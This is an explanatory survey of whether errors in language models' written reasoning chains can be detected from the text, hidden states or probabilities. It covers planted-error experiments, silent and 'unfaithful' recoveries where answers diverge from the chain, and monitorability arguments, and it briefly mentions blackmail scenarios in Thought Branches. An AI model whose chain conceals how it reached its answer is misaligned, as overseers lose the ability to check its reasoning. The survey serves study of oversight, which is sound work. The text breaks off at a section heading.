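# Whether errors in a model's reasoning chain can be detected from its written output alone

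## Written reasoning, its errors, and what it means to detect them

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering a problem. These steps are called a chain of thought, or chain for short. Models first wrote chains in response to prompts. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) recounts that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to make a model write its steps, and that it then made fewer errors. Developers have since trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length without such a phrase.

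A wrong step in a model's reasoning chain suggests that its answer may also be wrong, so chains are useful for supervising a model on problems whose answers are hard to check. How well a reader can detect errors from the text depends on the kind of mistake, what the reader is looking for, and whether the reader also has the question, the model's probabilities or its internal state.

### How a model writes a chain

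A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far and its weights, the numbers set by training, to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program that runs the model then picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Future Lens* (2023) describes this loop for the greedy case. A chain of two hundred tokens takes two hundred turns of the loop, with no separate stage at which the model checks a finished step before it starts the next.

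The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (*Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, 2025). If every token has a probability of 0.9, a chain of 100 tokens has a probability of about one in 38,000, so a long chain is improbable whether or not it is sound. Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and two bits when four tokens share it equally. High entropy means uncertainty about the next token but not necessarily about the problem, since the four candidates may be "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore".

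The model turns its input into the probabilities through a series of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds to it a contribution from attention, which draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and another from a small network that works on that token's vector alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) pictures the result as a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer. The vector in each cell is a hidden state. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) examines two open models. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, each token has 33 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, or about 135,000 numbers in total. The last hidden state in a row yields the probabilities for the next token. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state, that researchers train to predict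 a property such as whether the chain ends in a wrong answer.

### A misread question and its relatives

Consider this problem. A tank holds 80 litres of water. A pump removes a quarter of the water, and then a quarter of what remains. How much is left? The first round leaves 60 litres and the second leaves 45. Suppose a model writes:

1. The pump removes a quarter of the 80 litres, twice.
2. A quarter of 80 is 20, so the pump removes 40 litres in all.
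3. 80 − 40 = 40, so 40 litres are left.

The model misreads the question in step 1. Steps 2 and 3 introduce no new errors, since each follows from what comes before it and the arithmetic is correct. Someone who saw the three steps without the question would find no error.

This is a wrong setup, but a model can make other kinds of error on the same problem. It might write that a quarter of 80 is 20, which leaves 60, and that a quarter of 60 is 12, which leaves 48. Here the setup is right but one calculation is false, and a reader can detect the error from that line alone. Or the model might read the question correctly and then argue that a quarter and a quarter make a half, so half the water is left. The fractions are added correctly, but the inference is invalid because the two quarters are quarters of different amounts. Lastly, the whole chain might read: "The tank starts with 80 litres.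 After both rounds, 40 litres are left." Here the model never wrote down the faulty step. A reader who works the problem can tell that 40 is wrong, but not whether the model misread the question or made a bad inference, since both lead to 40. In the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that much multi-step reasoning is like this, taking place in the model's hidden states and appearing in the text only partly or not at all.

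Published classifications make similar distinctions. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) distinguishes false premises, false rules and calculator errors, and *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reserves "calculation" for slips that happen "despite a correct setup and plan". *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) divides wrong setups into prompt misinterpretations, which get the question wrong, and modelling errors, which turn the problem into the wrong equations or cases. The two can look identical in the written output. The schemes also classify some errors differently. Use of an unsuitable theorem is a conceptual error in *AMIR-GRPO* and a logical error for Yoshida and colleagues. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) thought sorting errors by type was intractable, so they did not ask annotators for types in *ProcessBench*, a collection of maths solutions in which experts marked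 the first wrong step.

Counts of error types therefore depend on who classifies the errors, but the rough proportions are still informative. Yoshida and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the 5,000 problems of the MATH test set, which range from secondary school to early university level, and classified 583 wrong answers by hand. They found logical errors in 230 cases, a misunderstanding of the problem in 185, faulty arithmetic or algebra in 135 and faulty knowledge of a concept in 32, with some answers in more than one class. Arithmetic and algebra mistakes, which a reader can catch from a single line, therefore appeared in fewer than a quarter of the failures. Among the 185 misunderstandings, 69 concerned a figure, table or graph, 53 ignored a condition in the problem and 31 added a condition that was not there. In another 37 cases the model derived the right result and then gave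 a different value as its final answer. These counts cover only one model and only its wrong answers, so they leave out mistakes in chains that still reached the right answer.

Steps 2 and 3 of the tank chain carry the misreading to the answer, which is called propagation, and papers differ on how to label such steps. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, separate "native" errors, which are faults in a step itself, from "accumulation" errors, which are valid steps based on a wrong premise. The tank chain has one native error and two accumulation errors. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong given the question and the steps before it, because they consider the status of everything after it debatable. For example, if a solution has computed x =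 2 where x should be 3, correct algebra on the 2 is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as correct if it merely restates the position, but as incorrect if it uses the earlier error to reach a new conclusion. The incorrect step inherits the type of the original mistake, so the tank chain would have three incorrect steps, all of them misreadings. A detector that flags only step 1 would therefore get full marks under Zheng and colleagues' convention but miss two of the three errors under *AudioProcessBench*'s.

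### Three tasks under one name

Studies use "error detection" to mean at least three different tasks. In the simplest, the detector reads a finished chain and judges whether the final answer is wrong. Labels for this task are easy to produce because a program can compare the answer with a reference. For instance, in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each chain and labelled a chain "wrong" if its final answer was incorrect.

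The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong chain a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9 and 0.5 to two wrong chains, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two right ones. Of the four possible pairs of a wrong chain and a right one, only the pair scored 0.5 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

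The measure needs no threshold, which makes comparisons easier. But anyone who acts on the scores has to choose one, and in the example a threshold of 0.55 flags one wrong chain and one right chain and misses the other wrong chain. The result also depends on which chains are paired. When the two chains in a pair answer different questions, a detector can order them correctly just by telling hard questions from easy ones.

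Locating the first error is harder. *ProcessBench* requires the detector to output the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right, and its labels come from people who read the solutions line by line. A detector that judges every final answer correctly could still fail at this task, because a chain can contain a wrong step and end at the right answer. On Omni-MATH, one of the benchmark's two sources of olympiad-level problems, annotators found a wrong step in 51.8 per cent of the solutions whose final answer was correct. Someone who knows that the tank holds 45 litres at the end can also reject the answer 40 without reading any of the steps, and so without locating the error.

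Forecasting means predicting whether a chain that has barely begun will end badly. Afzal and colleagues trained probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything that could contain an error. The probes predicted success or failure with 60 to 76.4 per cent accuracy on sets in which half the answers were right. Because the models decoded greedily, the prompt and the weights already fixed the entire chain, so a perfect forecaster would only need to know which questions the model gets wrong. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to use computing time, but making them is a different skill from reading an argument and finding the flaw.

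Similar forecasts exist for agents, which are models that work on a task over several rounds of action. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for predicting eventual failure after a single round in two settings. In a third setting, the AUROC was 0.591 after one round and 0.896 after three. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cuts off agents' runs after one, three, five or ten turns and tries to distinguish a hard task from a run that is going wrong.

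Forecasting an error is easily confused with detecting one. Yuan and colleagues also applied their probe to the first step alone, and they describe the signal there as preceding any error in the text. Their labels record only the final answer, so they cannot show that the first step was free of errors. In the tank chain, the first step is itself the error, so a detector that reacts to it is detecting an existing error rather than forecasting a later one.

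### How much the reader gets to see

At the lowest level of access, a reader has the chain but not the question, and can spot the false calculation in the tank problem (a quarter of 60 is 12) but not the misreading. A reader who also has the question can find the misreading by comparing step 1 with the question's wording.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much the question helps in detecting errors. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and trained probes on its hidden states to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Some invalid candidates used the same words as the true conclusion but exchanged the roles, as if "the dog chased the cat" had become "the cat chased the dog". On these, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.915 with the premises in the model's input and 0.592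 without them. There were only 46 such candidates, so the figures are rough, but the drop is large. On candidates that negated the true conclusion, the probe reached 0.933 even without the premises, apparently because a negated sentence often sounds implausible by itself. A good score without the question can therefore mean that the wording gives away the errors in that test, and the same detector may fail on errors that the wording doesn't reveal.

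A reader with token probabilities can see how strongly the model favoured each word it wrote. In the tank chain, they might show that the model gave "of what remains" almost as much probability as "of the 80 litres", which would direct the reader to the right place. A reader with hidden states has still more information, since the probabilities are computed from the last layer. Villuri and colleagues treat hidden states, output scores and answer as a hierarchy. Each level is a function of the one above it, so it can lose information but not add any. However, the hidden states are themselves a function of the full text, which complicates this order.

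### Whether hidden states hold more than the text

Probes sometimes beat classifiers that read the same chains as text, and it is tempting to conclude that the hidden states contain something that the text leaves out. For a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, the conclusion does not follow. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, sets out why. Let T be the prompt and the tokens so far, θ the weights and H the hidden states at every layer and position. Then

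H = f(θ, T).

Nothing in this computation is random. Chance enters only when the program samples a token, and the sampled token then stands in the text for everyone to read. A reader with T and θ can therefore run the model again and obtain every hidden state. By a standard result, the data-processing inequality, a computation on some data cannot increase what the data reveal about anything else. If Y is the fact of whether a chain is right, and I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another, then

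I(Y; H | θ) ≤ I(Y; T | θ).

The two sides are equal, because the text is also recoverable from the hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for essentially all settings of the weights, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. The paper's algorithm rebuilds the prompt exactly from one layer's states, trying candidate tokens at each position until one produces a match. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two different prompts with the same state. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) had already used the underlying argument to show that the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, hold exactly as much information about the grammar of a sentence as the sentence does.

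In a problem like the tank, the question alone determines that 45 litres remain, so a reader with unlimited computation could work that out without the model's weights. Denamganaï proves the general result that when the text determines a truth, neither a hidden state nor an explanation of one can give a reader more information about it than the text does.

Real readers have limited computation, and this is where hidden states can help. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in code. In classical information theory the coded message reveals as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since somebody with endless computing power could decrypt it. To an actual reader it reveals next to nothing until someone has done the decryption. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of predictors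 that a reader is able to use, and define the usable information that X provides about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The first term is the average error, in bits, of the best predictor in V when it is given no input. The second is the same quantity when the predictor is given X. The definition reduces to ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. With a smaller V, processing X can increase the usable information.

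In a hypothetical example, suppose half the chains in a set are wrong, so a predictor that reads nothing has an error of one bit per chain. The best linear classifier reduces this error to 0.95 bits using word counts and to 0.5 bits using hidden states. For a linear classifier, then, the word counts hold 0.05 bits of usable information about correctness and the hidden states hold 0.5, although the full text and the weights determine both. The model's layers made the information more accessible to a linear classifier, much as decryption made it more accessible in the other case. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about processed features in general, which add no information and can only make existing information easier to use.

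Any comparison between text and hidden states is therefore a comparison between the particular methods used to read them. Yuan and colleagues compare their probe with a classifier that uses word frequencies, and they interpret the gap in performance as information that the text lacks. The gap shows only that this classifier could not extract the information. A stronger method, such as having another language model solve the problem afresh, might well extract it from the same text. Pimentel and colleagues recognized that the quantity of interest was ease of extraction, but in 2020 they knew of no rigorous way to measure it, except possibly the framework of Xu and colleagues.

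The argument from determinism also depends on the reader having the whole text, and many readers do not. A user might see only a summary of the tank chain: "The model worked out how much water the pump removed and subtracted it from 80 litres." A summary is a function of the text, so it can contain less information than the text but not more. With the question and the answer, the user can still establish that 40 is wrong. But the summary omits the misreading in step 1, so the user cannot recover it from the summary, whereas the hidden states that the model computed over the full chain still reflect it.

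Denamganaï's experiments give some idea of how much a readable digest can lose, although the digests were short English explanations that a second model wrote from a single hidden state, not summaries of chains. A language model acting as judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from among close but false alternatives. On a scale where 0 per cent is a baseline with mismatched evidence and 100 per cent is a perfect score, the judge scored 92 to 100 per cent when it read the conversation itself. When it read the explanation instead, it scored 12 per cent for one model and about 25 per cent for another.

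A reader also needs the model's weights to recompute its hidden states. Denamganaï notes that hidden states carry traces of the weights, such as a disposition the model gained from fine-tuning, which may never show in the text. Lacking this access matters little when checking whether 40 litres is the right answer, but a great deal when working out what went wrong in the two-sentence version of the chain. Those two sentences don't show whether the model misread the problem or combined the fractions wrongly, so a reader who has only the text can only guess.

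## Experiments that plant an error and watch what the model writes next

Errors that models make by themselves are awkward to study because somebody has to find them first. Many researchers instead plant an error, so they know where it is and what the correct step would be. They take a chain that reaches the right answer, alter one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue, without telling it that they altered the step.

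In the tank problem, a sound chain starts by taking 20 litres from 80, which leaves 60. Suppose a researcher changes the 60 to 56 and has the model continue from there. If the model removes a quarter of the 56 and ends at 42 litres, the error has propagated. If it writes "Wait, 80 − 20 is 60" and ends at 45, it has made an explicit correction. If it ends at 45 without correcting the 56 in the text, it has made a silent recovery. Someone who reads only the text can see the false line and its consequences when the error propagates, and can see where the error was when the model explicitly corrects it. After a silent recovery, the reader can still find the false line but would be wrong to reject the answer because of it.

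### From changed answers to explained recoveries

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, planted errors to find out whether a model uses its reasoning chain. If a false step changes the answer, the model probably does. Their model had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains per question and about four sentences per chain. A second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the mistake was plausible at least 80 per cent of the time. The first model then wrote the rest of the chain and chose an answer. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The planted sentence changed the 24 to 20. The model then computed 6 per cent instead of 7.2, did not find 6 among the options and chose 4.67.

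The score was roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the mistake. It ranged from 0.52 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, to 0.07 on the easier of two sets of school science questions. Mistakes generally changed more answers on tasks where the model was less accurate without a chain. Without one, it got 28 per cent of the algebra problems and 96 per cent of the easy science questions right. When an answer stayed the same, the score does not show why. The model may have corrected the mistake in writing, recovered without mentioning it, or given an answer that never depended on the chain.

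In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) collected correct chains from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of arithmetic word problems, then changed one number on which the answer depended. Three annotators read the continuations and labelled each recovery faithful if the text accounted for it and unfaithful if it did not. For example, if the planted line gives three spiders 22 legs, a model might write that it made a mistake and recalculate, which is a faithful recovery. It might instead write "22 legs" and conclude in the next sentence that there are 24, which is unfaithful. A recovery also counts as faithful if the model redoes the sum or states the right value without comment.

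The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that most of these experiments use. The planted error added 1 or 101 to the correct value.

| Model | Size of error | All recoveries | Recoveries the text accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8% | 81.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7% | 1.8% |
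| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 31.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79.3% | 7.0% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4 explained most of its recoveries, while the other two almost never did. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters before the error with random ones, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 69.5 to 98.6 per cent, with nearly all of the recoveries unexplained. An instruction to notice and fix mistakes raised its rate of explained recoveries from 3.2 to 15.9 per cent. GPT-4 recovered less often once the chain had reused an error. It recovered from 78.6 per cent of false results that appeared once and 26.5 per cent of those that appeared twice.

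The paper infers that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery, because they respond differently to the same change. This evidence is suggestive, but the effects also differed between models. Random characters increased explained recoveries in GPT-4 but unexplained recoveries in Claude 3 Opus.

Later work cast doubt on the division between explicit and silent recovery. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) had a language model sort continuations into silent bypass, self-correction and propagation. They then re-sorted the continuations that had not propagated the error, using four versions of the instructions, and the share classed as silent ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. Two human annotators with written definitions agreed on 97.4 per cent of 500 cases, so people can make the distinction consistently, but they classed as silent many continuations that the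 model had labelled self-correction. The definitions hardly affect the count of propagated errors, which is based on the final answer. Figures for explicit and silent recovery can be compared only between studies that define them the same way.

### Difficulty, size and the kind of error

Jia and Mu's main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open model, and only questions it had answered correctly. Planted errors propagated in 3.9 per cent of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The GSM8K errors were changed numbers and operators, while the others were false statements in words, so the researchers tested the missing combinations to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of error. False statements on GSM8K propagated 6.5 per cent of the time, and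 changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic propagated 64.5 per cent of the time. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. This fits the result of Lanham and colleagues, since a model that can answer a question easily relies less on the damaged chain.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report the broadest comparison of models. They gave 13 models the first steps of a GSM8K solution, once intact and once corrupted, and compared the accuracy of the completed answers. They tested five kinds of corruption on 100 problems each. One falsified the result of a calculation, as in 9 × 4 = 15. Another switched units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds. The other three left out steps, padded a correct solution with irrelevant remarks, or added a false equation and attributed it to the problem's author.

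False calculations did the most damage, with an average loss of 18 percentage points. The losses varied greatly between models:

| Model | Accuracy from intact steps | Accuracy after a false calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT 4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
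| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

To describe the effect of size, Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy with corrupted steps by its accuracy with intact steps and fitted a line to the ratios. For false calculations, the ratio rises by 0.194 with every tenfold increase in parameters, from about 0.61 at 10 billion to 0.80 at 100 billion. The slope is 0.065 for changed units, about 0.03 for false attributions and for missing steps, and close to zero for padding, which hardly hurt any model. The line is only a rough guide, because the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models are guesses and larger models also differ from smaller ones in their training. Resistance to a planted error is good for accuracy, but it can also mean that the model relies less on its written steps. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues had also found that larger models relied less on their chains, and took this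 as a sign of less faithful reasoning.

Changing the units in a step lowered scores by 8.6 points on average, but the altered steps were often still true. In one problem about washing windows, the planted step correctly converted 160 minutes into 9,600 seconds. GPT 4o-mini answered 9,600, which was scored as wrong because the question asked for minutes. The paper acknowledges that some of the questions did not specify a unit.

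The false attributions lowered the score by only 2.8 points, but one case shows that an error can affect later steps without being repeated. A problem asks how many squats somebody will do if the number rises by 5 each day. After correct steps up to 45, the planted sentence claimed that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B then treated the daily increase itself as growing by 5, and answered 60. The planted 4 does not appear in the continuation, so a reader searching for it would find nothing, but a reader who compared the continuation with the question would easily see that the model had changed the problem.

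The term "planted arithmetic error" covers alterations with very different effects. On GSM8K, planted errors changed Gemma-2-9B's answers in 3.9 per cent of cases in one study, whereas Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points in the other. Model size may explain some of this difference, but the alterations also differed. Aravindan and Kejriwal falsify the result of a calculation, which the next step usually needs. Jia and Mu change a number or an operator anywhere in a step, so the correct result may still appear on the same line. The small errors that Yee and colleagues planted in Llama 3 70B were also false results, and they led to a wrong answer in 68 per cent of cases.

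### Reasoning models and expressions of doubt

Most of the models discussed so far write short solutions. Developers train reasoning models to produce long chains, and these models often stop to check or restart their work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model continued its own chain after an intervention at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the chain's length.

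The researchers used seven interventions. Two were harmless edits, a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of the chain up to that point. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic. After each intervention the model wrote eight continuations, and the researchers counted the model as robust on that problem if at least five reached the right answer.

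By this measure, most models were close to perfect on mathematics, science and logic. Early interventions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model was the weakest. The two strongest models stayed above 99 per cent accuracy even after five wrong steps, with room to reason between those steps. In another test, one model continued a chain that a different model had started, and recovery depended mainly on the model that continued it. QwQ-32B reached 97.1 per cent robustness when continuing chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached 67.1 per cent when continuing chains from QwQ-32B.

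These figures are generous for two reasons. The test included only problems that all the models had already solved, and at least one of the planted errors is not an error. The problem asks for a two-digit number N such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times N. In the paper's sample of a wrong step, the new number equals 500 plus N and is 12 less than nine times N, which is correct (N is 64). A language model wrote the planted steps, and if it often failed to make them wrong, some of the counted recoveries did not involve an error.

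After an intervention, the models often wrote "Wait" or something similar. Von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to label sentences that cast doubt on the preceding reasoning. These made up 15.3 per cent of sentences in undisturbed chains. The share jumped right after most interventions, more for noise and misleading text than for a correct step, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead removed hedges from the earlier text, which lowered the share there to 6.8 per cent. The model then continued in the same confident style, with a share of 7.6 per cent. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy the most consistently, although it did not change the meaning of the text.

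The paper concludes that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery, but its most direct test supports this only modestly. When the researchers appended "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems, robustness rose by up to 20.5 points if the planted text was about an unrelated topic, but by less than one point if it was a wrong step. Many models had little room to improve, so the test does not rule out a larger role for doubt. Doubt was also only slightly more common in the chains that ended correctly. A "Wait" can hint that something odd came just before it, but not necessarily an error, because models also wrote it after correct steps in an unfamiliar style.

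Recovery also takes extra text. After a planted wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote chains 9 to 32 per cent longer than the originals. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote nearly five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step, so the error cannot be the reason. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened chains by 53 to 665 per cent. Paraphrasing shortened the chains of four models by about 60 per cent.

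### Right answers after uncorrected errors

A reasoning model writes its chain and then a separate reply to the user, and the two can disagree. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the chain, let the model finish, and checked the chain's conclusion and the reply separately. In one case the chain kept the false sum and ended with $20, but the reply gave the right answer, $18.

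Three models based on DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, recovered silently in 55 to 78 per cent of the GSM8K cases and in 41 to 59 per cent of cases from MATH500, a harder set. On GSM8K they corrected the error within the chain less than 6 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B recovered silently less often, in 20.1 per cent of the GSM8K cases and 10.8 per cent of the MATH500 cases. Its chain returned to the right result in 42.7 and 81.9 per cent of cases, respectively.

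The pattern persisted on new, unpublished problems, so answers remembered from training data are unlikely to explain it. Another possible explanation is that the models ignored the chain and solved the problem again in the reply. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, and by making the reply begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recoveries still occurred. These controls weaken the second explanation but don't exclude it, because a chain usually repeats the numbers in the question and a model can recalculate from those. The results do establish that the reply is not a copy of the chain's conclusion.

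The researchers then looked for a trace of the recovery in the hidden states. They took 1,000 GSM8K questions and ran each one twice, with a sound chain and with a corrupted one, such that both runs ended in the right answer. In each run they averaged the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of the reply. With h_c for the average after the corrupted chain and h_s for the average after the sound one, the difference over n questions is

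v = (1/n) Σ (h_c − h_s).

They call v the critique vector. When projected onto the vocabulary, it favours words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "However". A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.996. That result alone is weak evidence about recovery, since only one of the two replies follows a text with a false sum. In a further comparison, recovered and unrecovered replies also differed when both followed corrupted chains, which is better evidence that v is related to recovery.

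The strongest evidence comes from steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the hidden states while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

With α = 1, all four models became about five points better at locating the error in flawed solutions from *ProcessBench*. On BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of logic and arithmetic chains with marked errors, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 52 to 56 per cent. A negative α made the models worse. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B overcame a planted error 77 per cent of the time without steering, nearly 90 per cent with a positive α and just above 50 per cent with a negative one. Part of the gain in locating errors may come from a greater tendency to report errors in general, since positive steering sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject sound solutions. But accuracy on sound solutions fell only slightly, and the combined score for flawed and sound solutions still rose.

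Silent recovery shows that a model can correct for an error without acknowledging it in its reasoning chain. The error can still be detected from the text, because a reader can see that a step such as 3 + 4 = 6 is false.

### A model's own errors and the same errors from someone else

The false sum in those experiments stands in the model's own chain. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether this makes a difference by placing the same error either in the model's reply or in the user's message. A model that has apparently just said that 1 + 1 is 3 may simply stop there. If the user says it, the same model objects and gives the right answer. Tsui measures the gap as

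blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5 per cent lower, in relative terms, when an error was the model's own than when it was the user's. A model with a blind spot of this size might reach the right answer in 60 per cent of cases when the error is the user's, but in only 21.3 per cent when the error is its own. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in solutions that language models had written. Lack of knowledge cannot explain why a model fails to correct its own error when it can correct the same error from a user.

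Training data probably explains much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training examples. The median per example was zero in several collections for ordinary models, and 30 and 170 in two collections of chains from reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples that contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. Just appending "Wait" to the error cut the average blind spot of the ordinary models by 89.3 per cent.

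The comparison changes the error's position as well as its apparent author. An error in the user's message is followed by a new reply from the model, whereas an error in the model's own reply comes at a point where the model would often stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two effects. Either way, a model that doesn't correct a false step while writing may reject it when it reads the step as someone else's work, so for a text-only detector, the lack of a correction is weak evidence that the step is sound.

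In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) left the models' own errors in place and planted doubt instead of new errors. Four open models stated their confidence after every step of a maths solution, and it still averaged 95 per cent or more at the first wrong step. Theron replaced this figure with either 10 or 95 per cent and let the model continue. Models corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often after the low figure than after the high one. But planting doubt after a correct step made models abandon sound reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points. Planting doubt is therefore useful only with another way to identify the wrong steps.

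### How far planted errors resemble natural ones

A planted error is realistic when a model might receive a false step from a search result, a tool or another model, and Jia and Mu present their experiments as a stand-in for these cases. The experiments are a much weaker stand-in for errors that a model makes by itself.

Planted errors can be easier to notice than errors a model makes on its own. Few models would write 9 × 4 = 15 unprompted, and models recover more often from larger errors, which suggests that they are more likely to correct conspicuous mistakes. Planted errors also tend to be of one type. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty chains that GPT-4 had produced without interference, and only seven introduced and propagated a calculation error of the kind they had planted. They took this as preliminary evidence that such errors occur naturally, but the other 67 chains failed in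 other ways.

The model also did not produce the planted error itself. When a researcher changes 60 litres to 56, the model keeps whatever ability led it to 60, and the right value still follows from the question. But when a model misreads "a quarter of what remains", the tendency that produced the misreading is still there when it writes the next step, and the rest of the chain may seem to confirm the error.

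*Thought Branches* (2025) gives some evidence that a sentence's effect on the outcome of a reasoning chain depends on whether the model wrote it. It compares foreign sentences, which the model did not write, with sentences of similar meaning that the model produced when it rewrote the same point in the chain many times. The foreign sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, while the model's own had larger effects. The main tests concern scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, not errors in mathematics. If the result also holds for false steps, experiments with foreign text underestimate how strongly a natural error affects what the model writes next.

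More realistic errors may not solve the problem. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on chains with planted errors to teach them to correct their own mistakes. The planted errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made naturally, and the method for generating them often gave a high probability to the exact mistake. The models still failed to carry the skill over to their own errors, so matching the content of those errors was not enough.

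In two of the studies above, models corrected natural errors much less often than planted ones. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Tsui therefore attributes the 64.5 per cent blind spot to the controlled design and does not treat it as an estimate of behaviour in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues also ran their reasoning models on GSM8K without planting errors. When a chain from one of the three R1 models reached a wrong conclusion, the reply was right in only 7 to 11 per cent of cases, far below the rate after planted errors. Difficulty explains part of the difference, since natural errors are concentrated in questions that a model finds hard, while the planted ones also fell on questions that it could easily solve.

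## Where unprompted failures begin and how the text continues

To study the errors a model makes by itself, researchers leave its reasoning chain unedited and look for the step where it went wrong. An early study used questions simple enough that a program, rather than a person, could judge every step.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

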